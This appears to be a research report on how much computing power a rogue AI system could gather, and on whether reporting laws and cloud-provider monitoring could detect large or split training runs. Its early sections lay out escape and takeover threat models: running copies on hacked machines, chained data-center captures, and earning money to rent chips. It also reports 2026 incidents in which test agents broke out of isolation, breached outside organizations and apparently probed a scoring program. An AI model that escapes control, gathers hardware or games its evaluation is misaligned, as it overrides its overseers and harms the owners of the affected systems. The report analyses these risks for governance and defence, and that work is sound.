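Sotala estimated how many copies of itself an AI could run on hacked computers. He assumed that the AI could control as many computers as the best human hackers, that each computer was 100 times as fast as a PC of the time, and that one copy needed 1e13 FLOP/s. He arrived at 12,000 copies, which he called relatively conservative. That figure is consistent with a botnet of 350,000 machines, the largest he cites, if each was 100 times as fast as the average computer in Folding@home, where 290,000 machines performed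 about 1e15 FLOP/s in total.

Together, those imaginary computers would perform 1.2e17 FLOP/s, about as much as 120 H100s at full speed. So a botnet that could run 12,000 copies of Sotala's digital mind would have less than a thousandth of the computing power the example run needs.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, added that an AI with some money could spend it all on renting a large amount of computing power for a short time, getting a bigger boost than its budget could otherwise support. They also cited two computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in 14 hours, and Slammer infected at least 75,000 within half an hour.

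An AI model couldn't spread that fast, because models are far larger than worms. Copying the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 18 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Most of the infected machines also wouldn't have enough memory to run the model.

### Hardware overhang

Sotala and Yampolskiy's larger concern was that plenty of suitable hardware might already exist when somebody first wrote the software for a human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which large amounts of hardware can be switched to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software is ready. Many more such systems would then quickly follow the first. If the software arrived while the hardware was still expensive, powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

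The size of an overhang depends on how much computing power a human-level system needs, which nobody knows. If it needed 1e14 FLOP/s and ran at 10% utilization, each H100 could run one copy. The 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been working at the end of 2025 could then run 16 million copies if they ran nothing else.

One objection is that slightly weaker systems would come before the first human-level one and would already be using the spare hardware, so the change would be gradual. This objection is less convincing if the crucial advance is a single new idea, because systems built without it might be too weak to make good use of the hardware.

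Some people argue that, because an overhang is dangerous, developers should advance quickly so that the smartest AI systems always need a large share of the world's computing power and can't suddenly multiply. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this reasoning because intelligence probably has threshold effects. Its example is the gradual transition from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence. If AI follows a similar path, a modest improvement could have very large consequences even if all the chips were already busy.

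When chips are busy, it is harder for an AI system or a human hacker to obtain hardware unnoticed. An overhang would be more dangerous if many chips were idle.

### When hacking could feed itself

An AI system might be able to use captured computers to capture more. It could break into one data center, use the chips there to run extra copies of itself, and have them attack better-protected targets. If this worked reliably enough, a small improvement in hacking skill could lead to a sudden jump in the computing power the AI controlled.

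The number of captured data centers can jump suddenly once each capture leads, on average, to more than one other. If each captured data center led to an average of 0.9 further captures before its owner shut the intruder out, one break-in would lead to about ten in total, and then the spread would stop. At an average of 1.1, the number of new captures would double about every seven rounds and keep growing until the targets ran out or the defenders improved.

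Defenses would probably improve well before an AI system reached that threshold. Human hackers and less capable AI systems would already have attacked the easiest targets, giving owners a reason to fix them. The AI would also have to reach a second data center before anyone noticed it in the first. It may have some time to do so, since the hackers who broke into the supercomputer at Bath in 2020 may have had up to ten days before staff disconnected it.

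An AI system might also attempt attacks that a cautious human criminal would avoid. That makes early, clumsy failures more likely, and these would warn defenders. But the AI might also try a dangerous attack even when its chances of success were poor.

The threshold argument depends on more chips making the AI better at hacking. Extra copies can try more targets at once, and extra computing time can help a model solve harder problems, but neither changes the model's parameters. A substantially better model would normally require more training, which takes far more hardware.

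### Running a model and training its successor

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example of the difference in scale because anyone can download its parameters. They require two eight-chip H100 servers at 16 bits each, or one server if rounded to 8 bits. The table uses the rental price of $2.95 per H100-hour and assumes 35% utilization for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further.

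| Job | H100s | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Run Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits | 8 | $570 |
| Run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits | 16 | $1,130 |
| Fine-tune it on a billion tokens in 15 hours | 128 | $9,100 |
| Train it from the beginning in 72 days | 16,000 | $1.1 million |
| Perform 5e26 FLOP in 100 days | 165,000 | $11.7 million |

The example run therefore needs about 10,000 times as many chips as running Llama at 16 bits. If an AI system had only the two servers, the run would take 2,800 years. An AI system with a modest number of chips could fine-tune an existing model, even though it couldn't train a new one of frontier size.

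Two servers can also do more than one job at a time. Llama needs about 8.1e11 FLOP to process each token, or 2 per parameter. At 10% utilization, the servers' 16 H100s could generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 160 streams of work at 12 tokens a second each. Long documents would reduce that number because information about them takes up memory.

Each of those streams uses about 1e13 FLOP/s, the same figure Sotala assumed for a digital mind. Llama is far less capable than the minds he imagined, but his figure was a reasonable guess for running a large model of the 2020s. Llama would run very slowly on home PCs. If each had a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, one copy of Llama would occupy 68 of them, and every token would have to pass through all 68 in turn. At 50 milliseconds per connection, the model would write one token every 3.4 seconds, so an answer of a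 thousand tokens would take almost an hour. An AI system could avoid this delay by using a smaller, weaker model that fits on a single card.

Holden Karnofsky approached the difference from the other direction in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog. He asked what a developer could do with the training hardware once the training was over. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 1e30 FLOP to train and 1e14 FLOP/s to run. Then

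1e30 FLOP ÷ 1e14 FLOP/s = 1e16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

so the same amount of computing could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

These numbers depend on a training run far larger than any known today. A run of 1e30 FLOP is 2,000 times larger than the example run and would need 330 million H100s for 100 days, about 16 times as many H100-equivalents as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, the example run's 5e26 FLOP could run about 160,000 copies for a year. That is still a very large workforce if each copy can do what a skilled person does.

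Karnofsky's calculation starts with the developer's own cluster, so the developer is in the best position to run huge numbers of copies of the model. An AI system that escaped with its parameters would lose access to that cluster and have to start again with whatever hardware it could find.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that can use software and carry out tasks over many steps) broke into real organizations' computers. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13.

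METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills and believed they were isolated from one another. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

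This is strong evidence that AI agents can gain access to a well-known technology company's systems and cooperate on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they can gather computing power. OpenAI had started the agents for its own test, so we can't infer from their number how many copies they could have run on captured machines. If METR is right about the agents' aim, they were looking for information, not for chips to train a model.

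Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests, some of which took place as early as April, were misconfigured. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Even if all 15 had been eight-chip H100 servers, which is very unlikely, they would have had 120 H100s in total, less than a thousandth of what the example run needs.

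A model that breaks into a computer also hasn't necessarily copied itself there. Agents usually run on their developer's servers and send commands to other machines, so the developer can stop them by shutting down its own hardware. To keep running after a shutdown, an agent would need to obtain its parameters, move them and run them on other chips, or switch to an open-weight model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills that an AI system would need to replicate itself. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But a real attempt would require many skills in succession, against defenders who could respond. If it took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it would succeed about 8% of the time. An AI system could retry failed steps, though each failure might alert someone.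 The tests also cover only running copies of a model, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that the model could assemble the chips to train its successor.

### Could it catch up with lawful developers?

An AI system that began with a few servers would have to expand very quickly. Going from 16 H100s to 165,000 takes a little more than 13 doublings, and the number needed would rise in the meantime. If frontier training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, a system that doubled its hardware every six months would fall further behind, because its hardware would grow only fourfold a year. It would catch up in about eight years if it doubled its hardware every three months, or in about sixteen and a half months if it doubled it every month. Even in the faster case, it would by then need about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as many as Colossus 2 has now.

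Earning the money for the first few doublings may not be hard. If two rented servers cost $1,130 a day and support 160 streams of work, each stream needs to earn only about $7 a day to cover its costs. Sotala thought an AI might use a front company, or earn money on behalf of a human owner. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could trade on financial markets, do valuable research, and recruit people to rent servers for them.

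Competition would make this much less profitable. Anyone can rent the same servers, run the same open-weight model and sell the same work. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people would keep making copies of a digital worker until its wage fell to the cost of the hardware. An AI system paying normal rent would then have almost nothing left to expand with. Free, hacked hardware would give it an advantage until the owners noticed. A better model than its competitors had would also give it an advantage, but if it had stolen a frontier model, the developer would have the same model and far more chips.

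Research doesn't turn into money immediately either. A new medicine needs trials and approval, and a new machine needs a factory. Software and trading are faster, but they are also where lawful companies can most easily use their own AI systems.

Karnofsky thinks an AI system could be dangerous with less computing power than the leading companies have. If developers kept human-level AI to a small part of the world's hardware, he argues, a single system could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then earn money and rent more. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." If AI systems were already common, an escaped one would face more competition for servers, but Karnofsky thinks it might also find allies among the systems that companies were using. In that case, the companies' much larger supply of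 chips would offer less protection.

That argument is about running capable models, which takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run. An AI system that controlled 1,000 well-connected H100s without interruption would have less than a thousandth of the computing capacity that OpenAI was using in December 2025. It could run about 10,000 streams of Llama 3.1 405B at once, but it would need 45 years to complete the example training run.

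## Which rules require large compute use to be reported?

Laws on large training runs put nearly all their duties on the model's developer, not on the company whose chips it uses. A developer that rents computers may therefore be the only party required to tell a government about the run. If the computers are hacked, the hackers won't report the run, and the owners can't report it unless they discover it.

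Most of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a cluster size above which a legal duty applies. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026, with one proposed treaty for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has duties | Who receives the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Runs above 1e26 FLOP, clusters above 1e20 FLOP/s | Developers and cluster operators | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
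| Proposed US know-your-customer rule | No fixed figure | US cloud providers, for foreign customers | Commerce Department | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized |
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | Developers | European Commission | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP | Developers | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1e26 FLOP | Developers | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
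| Illinois SB 315 | 1e26 FLOP | Developers | State emergency agency | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | Runs above 1e22 FLOP, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Developers and chip owners | Treaty authorities | Proposal only |

### Duties on developers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 1e26 FLOP reporting threshold. Developers had to report larger runs to the Commerce Department and describe their cybersecurity and risk management. Rahman notes that the threshold was only 1e23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration later created a voluntary system for frontier models, but its order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to choose a compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes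 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of any law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Article 52 also requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. No US law now in force requires a similar notice.

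The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer and its chips are located. A company that trained a model entirely in Texas could still have to notify the Commission, but a company that rented chips in Germany would not if it never offered the model in the EU.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Splitting a run among several providers therefore doesn't reduce the developer's total.

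But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to announce a training run. A developer that releases a model above the threshold has to publish a short transparency report, covering details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, they must send California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the most likely way for the state to learn about a model before its release.

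New York and Illinois copied much of this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the final RAISE Act, uses the same 1e26 threshold and revenue test, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

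Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also has a 72-hour deadline. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins points out in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the California and New York laws have no similar requirement.

Both new laws require large developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement doesn't have to include how much computing power a developer uses or where that computing power is located, although the state agencies can ask for more information. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, compared with $1.2 billion for the chip time in the example run of 5e26 FLOP. Other violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million the first time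 and $3 million after that.

A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and rent enough chips for the example run while its revenue stayed below $500 million. The revenue test would then exempt it from the disclosure statements, quarterly summaries and audits. If it never released the model, it would have little to report unless a critical incident occurred.

All these laws also depend on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK (where developers cooperate with the government voluntarily) have no independent technical way to check reported training compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. The Illinois audits may improve checks on companies that have already identified themselves as large developers, but they won't find companies that haven't.

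### Duties on owners and cloud providers

The revoked executive order covered machines as well as models. Companies, including cloud providers, had to report any cluster with a speed above 1e20 operations a second and network links above 100 gigabits a second. At 8-bit precision, that speed takes about 50,000 H100s. The largest sites would have had to be reported, but almost every cluster a start-up could rent would have been too small.

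In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader know-your-customer rule, similar to those that require banks to verify who their customers are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* describes two main requirements: US cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The rule would cover both customers who share a machine and those who rent a dedicated one. US providers would also be responsible for foreign companies that resell their services.

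The department has apparently not adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not finalized, although its copy of the text dates from March 2025. Two executive orders directed the department to write the rule, and Trump has revoked the one that dealt with AI training. The other, which he signed in January 2021, calls for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. A future rule could therefore keep the identity checks even if it dropped the reports on AI training.

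Privacy groups objected to the proposal, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* objects that providers would have to ask Americans for documents too, to find out which customers were foreign. It also objects that they would have to store foreign customers' payment details and internet addresses for long periods. CDT argues that US law forbids providers from giving the government some of this information without a subpoena or similar legal process, and that the definition of a reportable AI model is vague enough to include many ordinary ones.

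A narrower design might avoid some of these problems. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a compute threshold. Providers wouldn't need to look at customers' data or programs. They already count chip-hours for billing, so the extra work should be modest.

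Egan and Heim's design would work well for a customer with one provider. Unless providers shared their totals, however, a customer could evade it by splitting a large job into parts that each stay below a threshold, which is called compute structuring. Sharing totals would be difficult because the providers may be competitors in countries with different privacy laws. A government could collect the totals instead, but it would need the other governments involved to cooperate.

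The US remote-access rule of November 2026 requires checks on customers, but only to find out whether they are Chinese or from another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center refuses to give a chip supplier this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This gives data centers a strong reason to check who owns their tenants, but the rule doesn't create a general duty to report large training runs.

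Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help the government count the chips in the country, but they wouldn't show who is renting the chips or what the renters are training.

### The strictest proposal

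A treaty proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would regulate both training runs and computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The researchers believe that building such a system with current methods could cause human extinction.

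Their treaty divides training runs into three groups:

- Developers could carry out runs below 1e22 FLOP without permission.
- Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- The treaty would prohibit runs above 1e24 FLOP.

Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 35% utilization, 16 H100s would take three weeks to perform 1e22 FLOP and almost six years to perform 1e24, so a single cluster below this hardware limit is too slow to complete a prohibited run in a useful time.

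Several clusters together would be faster than one. Rahman estimates that clusters of about this size could together perform 1e24 FLOP for $1.6 million, 1e25 for $31 million and 1e26 for $3.8 billion. Such a run would still break the treaty, but the authorities would find it harder to detect. He therefore recommends that the treaty also limit the total memory of an unregistered cluster, because a cluster with little memory can't hold a large model.

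The cost rises so steeply because training across thousands of small clusters is inefficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one trained on a single cluster with about 2e25 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Their thresholds are so low that the treaty would affect far more organizations than any current law. Princeton's 300 H100s, for example, could perform 1e22 FLOP in about a day.

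### One run rented in three countries

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with slightly more than 1e25 FLOP. It needs about 3,300 H100s for 100 days, which cost $23 million at $2.95 per chip-hour. It rents 1,100 from each of three providers, in the United States, Germany and Malaysia, and uses low-communication training to train the model across the three clusters. Each provider supplies about 3.3e24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

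| Rule | Who would have to tell a government about this run? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The start-up, if it puts the model on the EU market |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nobody, because the run is about a tenth of the threshold |
| US order of 2023, if it were still in force | Nobody, because the run and the clusters are too small |
| Proposed US know-your-customer rule, if adopted | The US provider, if the start-up is foreign and the provider knows it could be training a model of the kind the rule covers |
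| US remote-access rule | A company seeking a US license for the German or Malaysian chips, if the start-up's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | All three providers would need monitoring, and the run would be illegal |

If the start-up is American and offers the model only in the United States, nobody has to tell any government about the run. Having the chips in Germany doesn't by itself give the German provider a duty under the AI Act. The Malaysian provider may soon have to report its chip imports and electricity use, but it wouldn't have to mention the start-up.

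If the start-up offers the model in the EU, the start-up itself has to notify the Commission. None of the providers would notice if it didn't, because each has supplied less than 1e25 FLOP and may not know about the other two. The Commission would have to learn about the run from the start-up's employees or published information about the model, or by asking questions.

A Chinese start-up would face much closer checks. Under the November rule's scoring system, 1,100 H100s are well over the limit of about 758 at a single data center. Splitting the chips across several sites wouldn't necessarily help, because Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers. This partly addresses compute structuring. The rule doesn't cover the American cluster, but lawmakers could use the same approach in a general reporting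 law.

If the run were fifty times larger, the start-up would be training a frontier model under the California law. But if its revenue was below $500 million, it would mainly have to publish a report on release and disclose critical incidents. The EU notice would still be the only one triggered by the amount of training compute.

### The same capability with less computing

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take

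C ÷ g^t

after t years. With a gain of 3 times a year, a capability that needed 1e26 FLOP needs 1e25 after about two years. The rent for the chips would drop from $230 million to $23 million even if hourly prices stayed the same.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP | Time from 1e26 to 1e24 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could match the example run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
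| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 2.3 years |

The last column is the most worrying for MIRI's treaty, because a cluster of 16 H100s would not have to be registered. The estimates differ too much to show whether this is a problem for the late 2020s or the mid-2030s. They also assume that the gains continue at a steady rate, which is not guaranteed.

Some strong models are already below the thresholds. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as close to the frontier in late 2025, but training them took only about 4e24 and 5e24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 is not a "frontier model" under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

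The largest training runs keep growing, so more models will cross any fixed threshold. Only a handful of models exceed 1e26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring mention projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some experts therefore want higher thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP and review it regularly.

If a law is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, its compute threshold has to rise with the frontier. The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

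California's legislature chose the first purpose. It wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies, and it acknowledged in SB 53 that those companies' models might later become dangerous and require another law. MIRI chose the second purpose, which explains most of the hundredfold difference between its ban at 1e24 FLOP and California's threshold.

### Models that anyone can download

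Open-weight models are a more immediate problem for compute thresholds because anyone can download their trained parameters and fine-tune them without doing any pretraining. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4e21 FLOP, roughly a forty-thousandth of the 1e26 threshold. Even MIRI's treaty would normally allow a training run that small without approval.

The state laws count fine-tuning as well as the original training. However, California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 1e26 FLOP to train a model. A person who downloads such a model and adds a little training doesn't appear to meet this definition. The original developer does, and must publish a transparency report before or at release, but the law can't be used to recall the model afterward.

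MIRI's treaty partly addresses this with a separate limit, which Rahman gives as 1e23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. That would still allow Llama 3.1 405B to be fine-tuned on about 40 billion tokens, which is far fewer than the 15.6 trillion in its original training run but enough to change its behavior considerably.

Barnett, another MIRI researcher, concludes that governments would have to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because controlling it afterward would be much harder. A few chips could run it. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so people can easily copy them, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If the dangerous model became public, rules would have to cover even very small clusters.

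However, large training runs still matter when open-weight models are available. A downloaded model gives its new owner existing capabilities, plus whatever a modest amount of extra training can add. Someone who wants to go well beyond the best open-weight model still needs a better training method or much more computing power. The threshold can still detect many of those attempts, but it doesn't detect the far larger number of people who use models others have released.

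### Lowering the threshold

Governments can respond to efficiency gains by lowering the thresholds. If 1e26 FLOP was the right threshold in October 2023 and efficiency has improved threefold each year, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 is about 3e24 FLOP. The threshold in the US state laws hasn't changed.

The EU can adjust its threshold most easily, because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission update it without a new law. The Act has no formula for automatic updates, so the Commission must decide when to change the threshold and by how much. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must aim to keep the definition focused on the frontier, so the threshold is more likely to rise than fall.

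A lower threshold would also require regulators to check runs by many more developers. The chip time for a run of 1e24 FLOP costs a hundredth as much as for one of 1e26, so many companies and some universities could afford it. Most of these runs would be harmless, and the extra paperwork would be hardest on small developers.

Barnett thinks lowering thresholds alone would not restrain AI for long. To restrain it for more than a few months, governments would probably also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such restrictions would be much more intrusive than a reporting law, since they would limit what scientists may study and publish. They would also be difficult to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves.

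A better defense of compute thresholds in a reporting law is that they don't have to catch every dangerous model, only the first one with a new capability, which will usually come from a very large run. Developers can also calculate training compute before they start, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. Regulators can therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, then judge those models by testing their capabilities.

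If efficiency triples each year, such a filter would give a government about two years between the first model trained with 1e26 FLOP and an equally capable one trained with 1e25. It could use that time to test the model, warn likely targets of misuse and decide whether to lower the threshold. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, it would have only seven months. In either case, the government would lose part of that time if it first heard of the model on the day of release, after the developer had used it privately for months. Current US state laws allow this for developers below the revenue limit.

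## What can cloud providers and outside observers detect?

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and how hard the chips are working, but not what the same customer does with other providers. An outside observer can find a large data center from the air but usually can't tell who is using it or for what. Providers and observers both get much better evidence about large clusters than about small, scattered groups of chips.

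### What a provider already records

The first signal is the customer's identity. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers log in from. Ansari describes stricter checks that would also cover a company's real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. A check of the customer's name alone would have missed ByteDance, whose lease in Norway was in the name of Spring. But even a complete identity check doesn't show what a customer is computing.

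Cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing, and can use them to estimate roughly how much compute a customer used. If Meta had rented the 16,000 H100s on which it trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, the provider could have estimated the training compute at 3e25 to 5e25 FLOP from the bill alone, assuming typical utilization. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.8e25. However, the bill would have looked the same if the chips had spent those 72 days answering users' questions.

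Network traffic can help providers distinguish inference, ordinary training, and training spread across data centers. An inference service constantly receives requests and sends out answers. An ordinary training job exchanges huge amounts of data inside its cluster but usually sends little outside it while running. If a job looks like training but regularly sends data to another data center, it may be part of a larger run. A provider can measure how much data a job sends and see where it goes without reading it.

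At frontier scale, even compressed updates add up to a lot of data. If several clusters trained a model of Llama's size with the compression used for Covenant-72B, in batches of four million tokens, each cluster would upload about 1.4 million gigabytes over the 72 days, an average of 230 megabytes a second. A provider would almost certainly measure this traffic, but it wouldn't prove anything by itself, because other customers also move large amounts of data.

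Power use and chip activity can also indicate training, which keeps chips near full load for weeks, while the load from inference should rise and fall with users' demand. Ansari reports that researchers have trained programs to recognize AI training from measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use, and that these programs were right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model.

That accuracy is less impressive when training jobs are rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the program was right about 95% of each kind, it would find 95 of them but also flag 495 other jobs. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only jobs that use thousands of chips, which are few enough to examine individually. A bigger weakness is that the tests used data from customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested how well the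 programs detect training that a customer is trying to disguise.

### Finding a job that someone has split up

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for providers to detect compute structuring by finding the parts of a split job and adding them together. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run.
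- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and chip activity without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish a training run within about 18 months.

The method has two stages. In the first, a provider compares each job with limits on total computing, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, it counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two limits, and as something else if it exceeds none.

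Seferis and Fist suggest a total computing limit of 1e24 FLOP if the legal threshold is 1e26, so that the first stage also catches fairly small parts of a run. They would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years. Completing a 1e26 FLOP run in three years would take about 3,000 H100s at 35% utilization.

The second stage covers all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the computing in jobs that follow one another, because a developer could save a half-trained model at the end of one job and continue training it in the next. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined computing or speed is over the limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

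The start-up that rents 1,100 H100s from each of three providers trains a model with slightly more than 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24 per provider. If the legal threshold were the EU's 1e25, the same ratio would put the first-stage limit at 1e23. Each provider's share is 33 times that limit, so all three jobs would be recorded as possible training. But each share is only a third of the legal threshold. To see that the total exceeds it, someone would need all three records and a common way to identify the customer in them. Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by code numbers instead of names to protect their privacy.

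Most of the measurements needed to detect a split training job already exist, but providers do not share them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also think that the amount of data sent and its destination addresses could reveal such a job, but that detection would be hard unless providers share information. They warn that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow to keep up with low-communication training.

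### How convincing is the method?

Seferis and Fist support their method with arguments, not experiments. They didn't run it on real cloud records, so there is no measured rate of missed runs or false alarms. Their best argument is that disguising a job can only add activity, because the training still needs the same amount of arithmetic. A job that is over the limits therefore stays over them.

Large inference services also exceed these limits. The method would probably classify most of the big jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic run on rented chips as training or potential training. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because so few customers work at this scale. Their method is therefore better seen as a way to choose which customers an inspector should question than as a way to detect training.

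The assumption about the number of providers is also weaker than it looks. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but many more can host part of one, so a reporting system that included only the largest providers would have gaps.

Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method would fail completely, when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale because the experiments they knew of used only four servers and reduced communication about 500-fold. Covenant-72B has since reduced uploads about 4,400-fold with around 17 participants at a time. The resulting traffic would still be noticeable if each part were a large cluster, but the argument is much weaker for a run with many small parts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements is less optimistic about indirect monitoring in general, warning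 that it is hard to make reliable against a determined opponent, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to distribute.

### What satellites, permits and power demand reveal

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn without a provider's help. In November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's capacity. These percentages are uncertain, but the increase suggests that many sites had been missing only because no one had looked into them yet.

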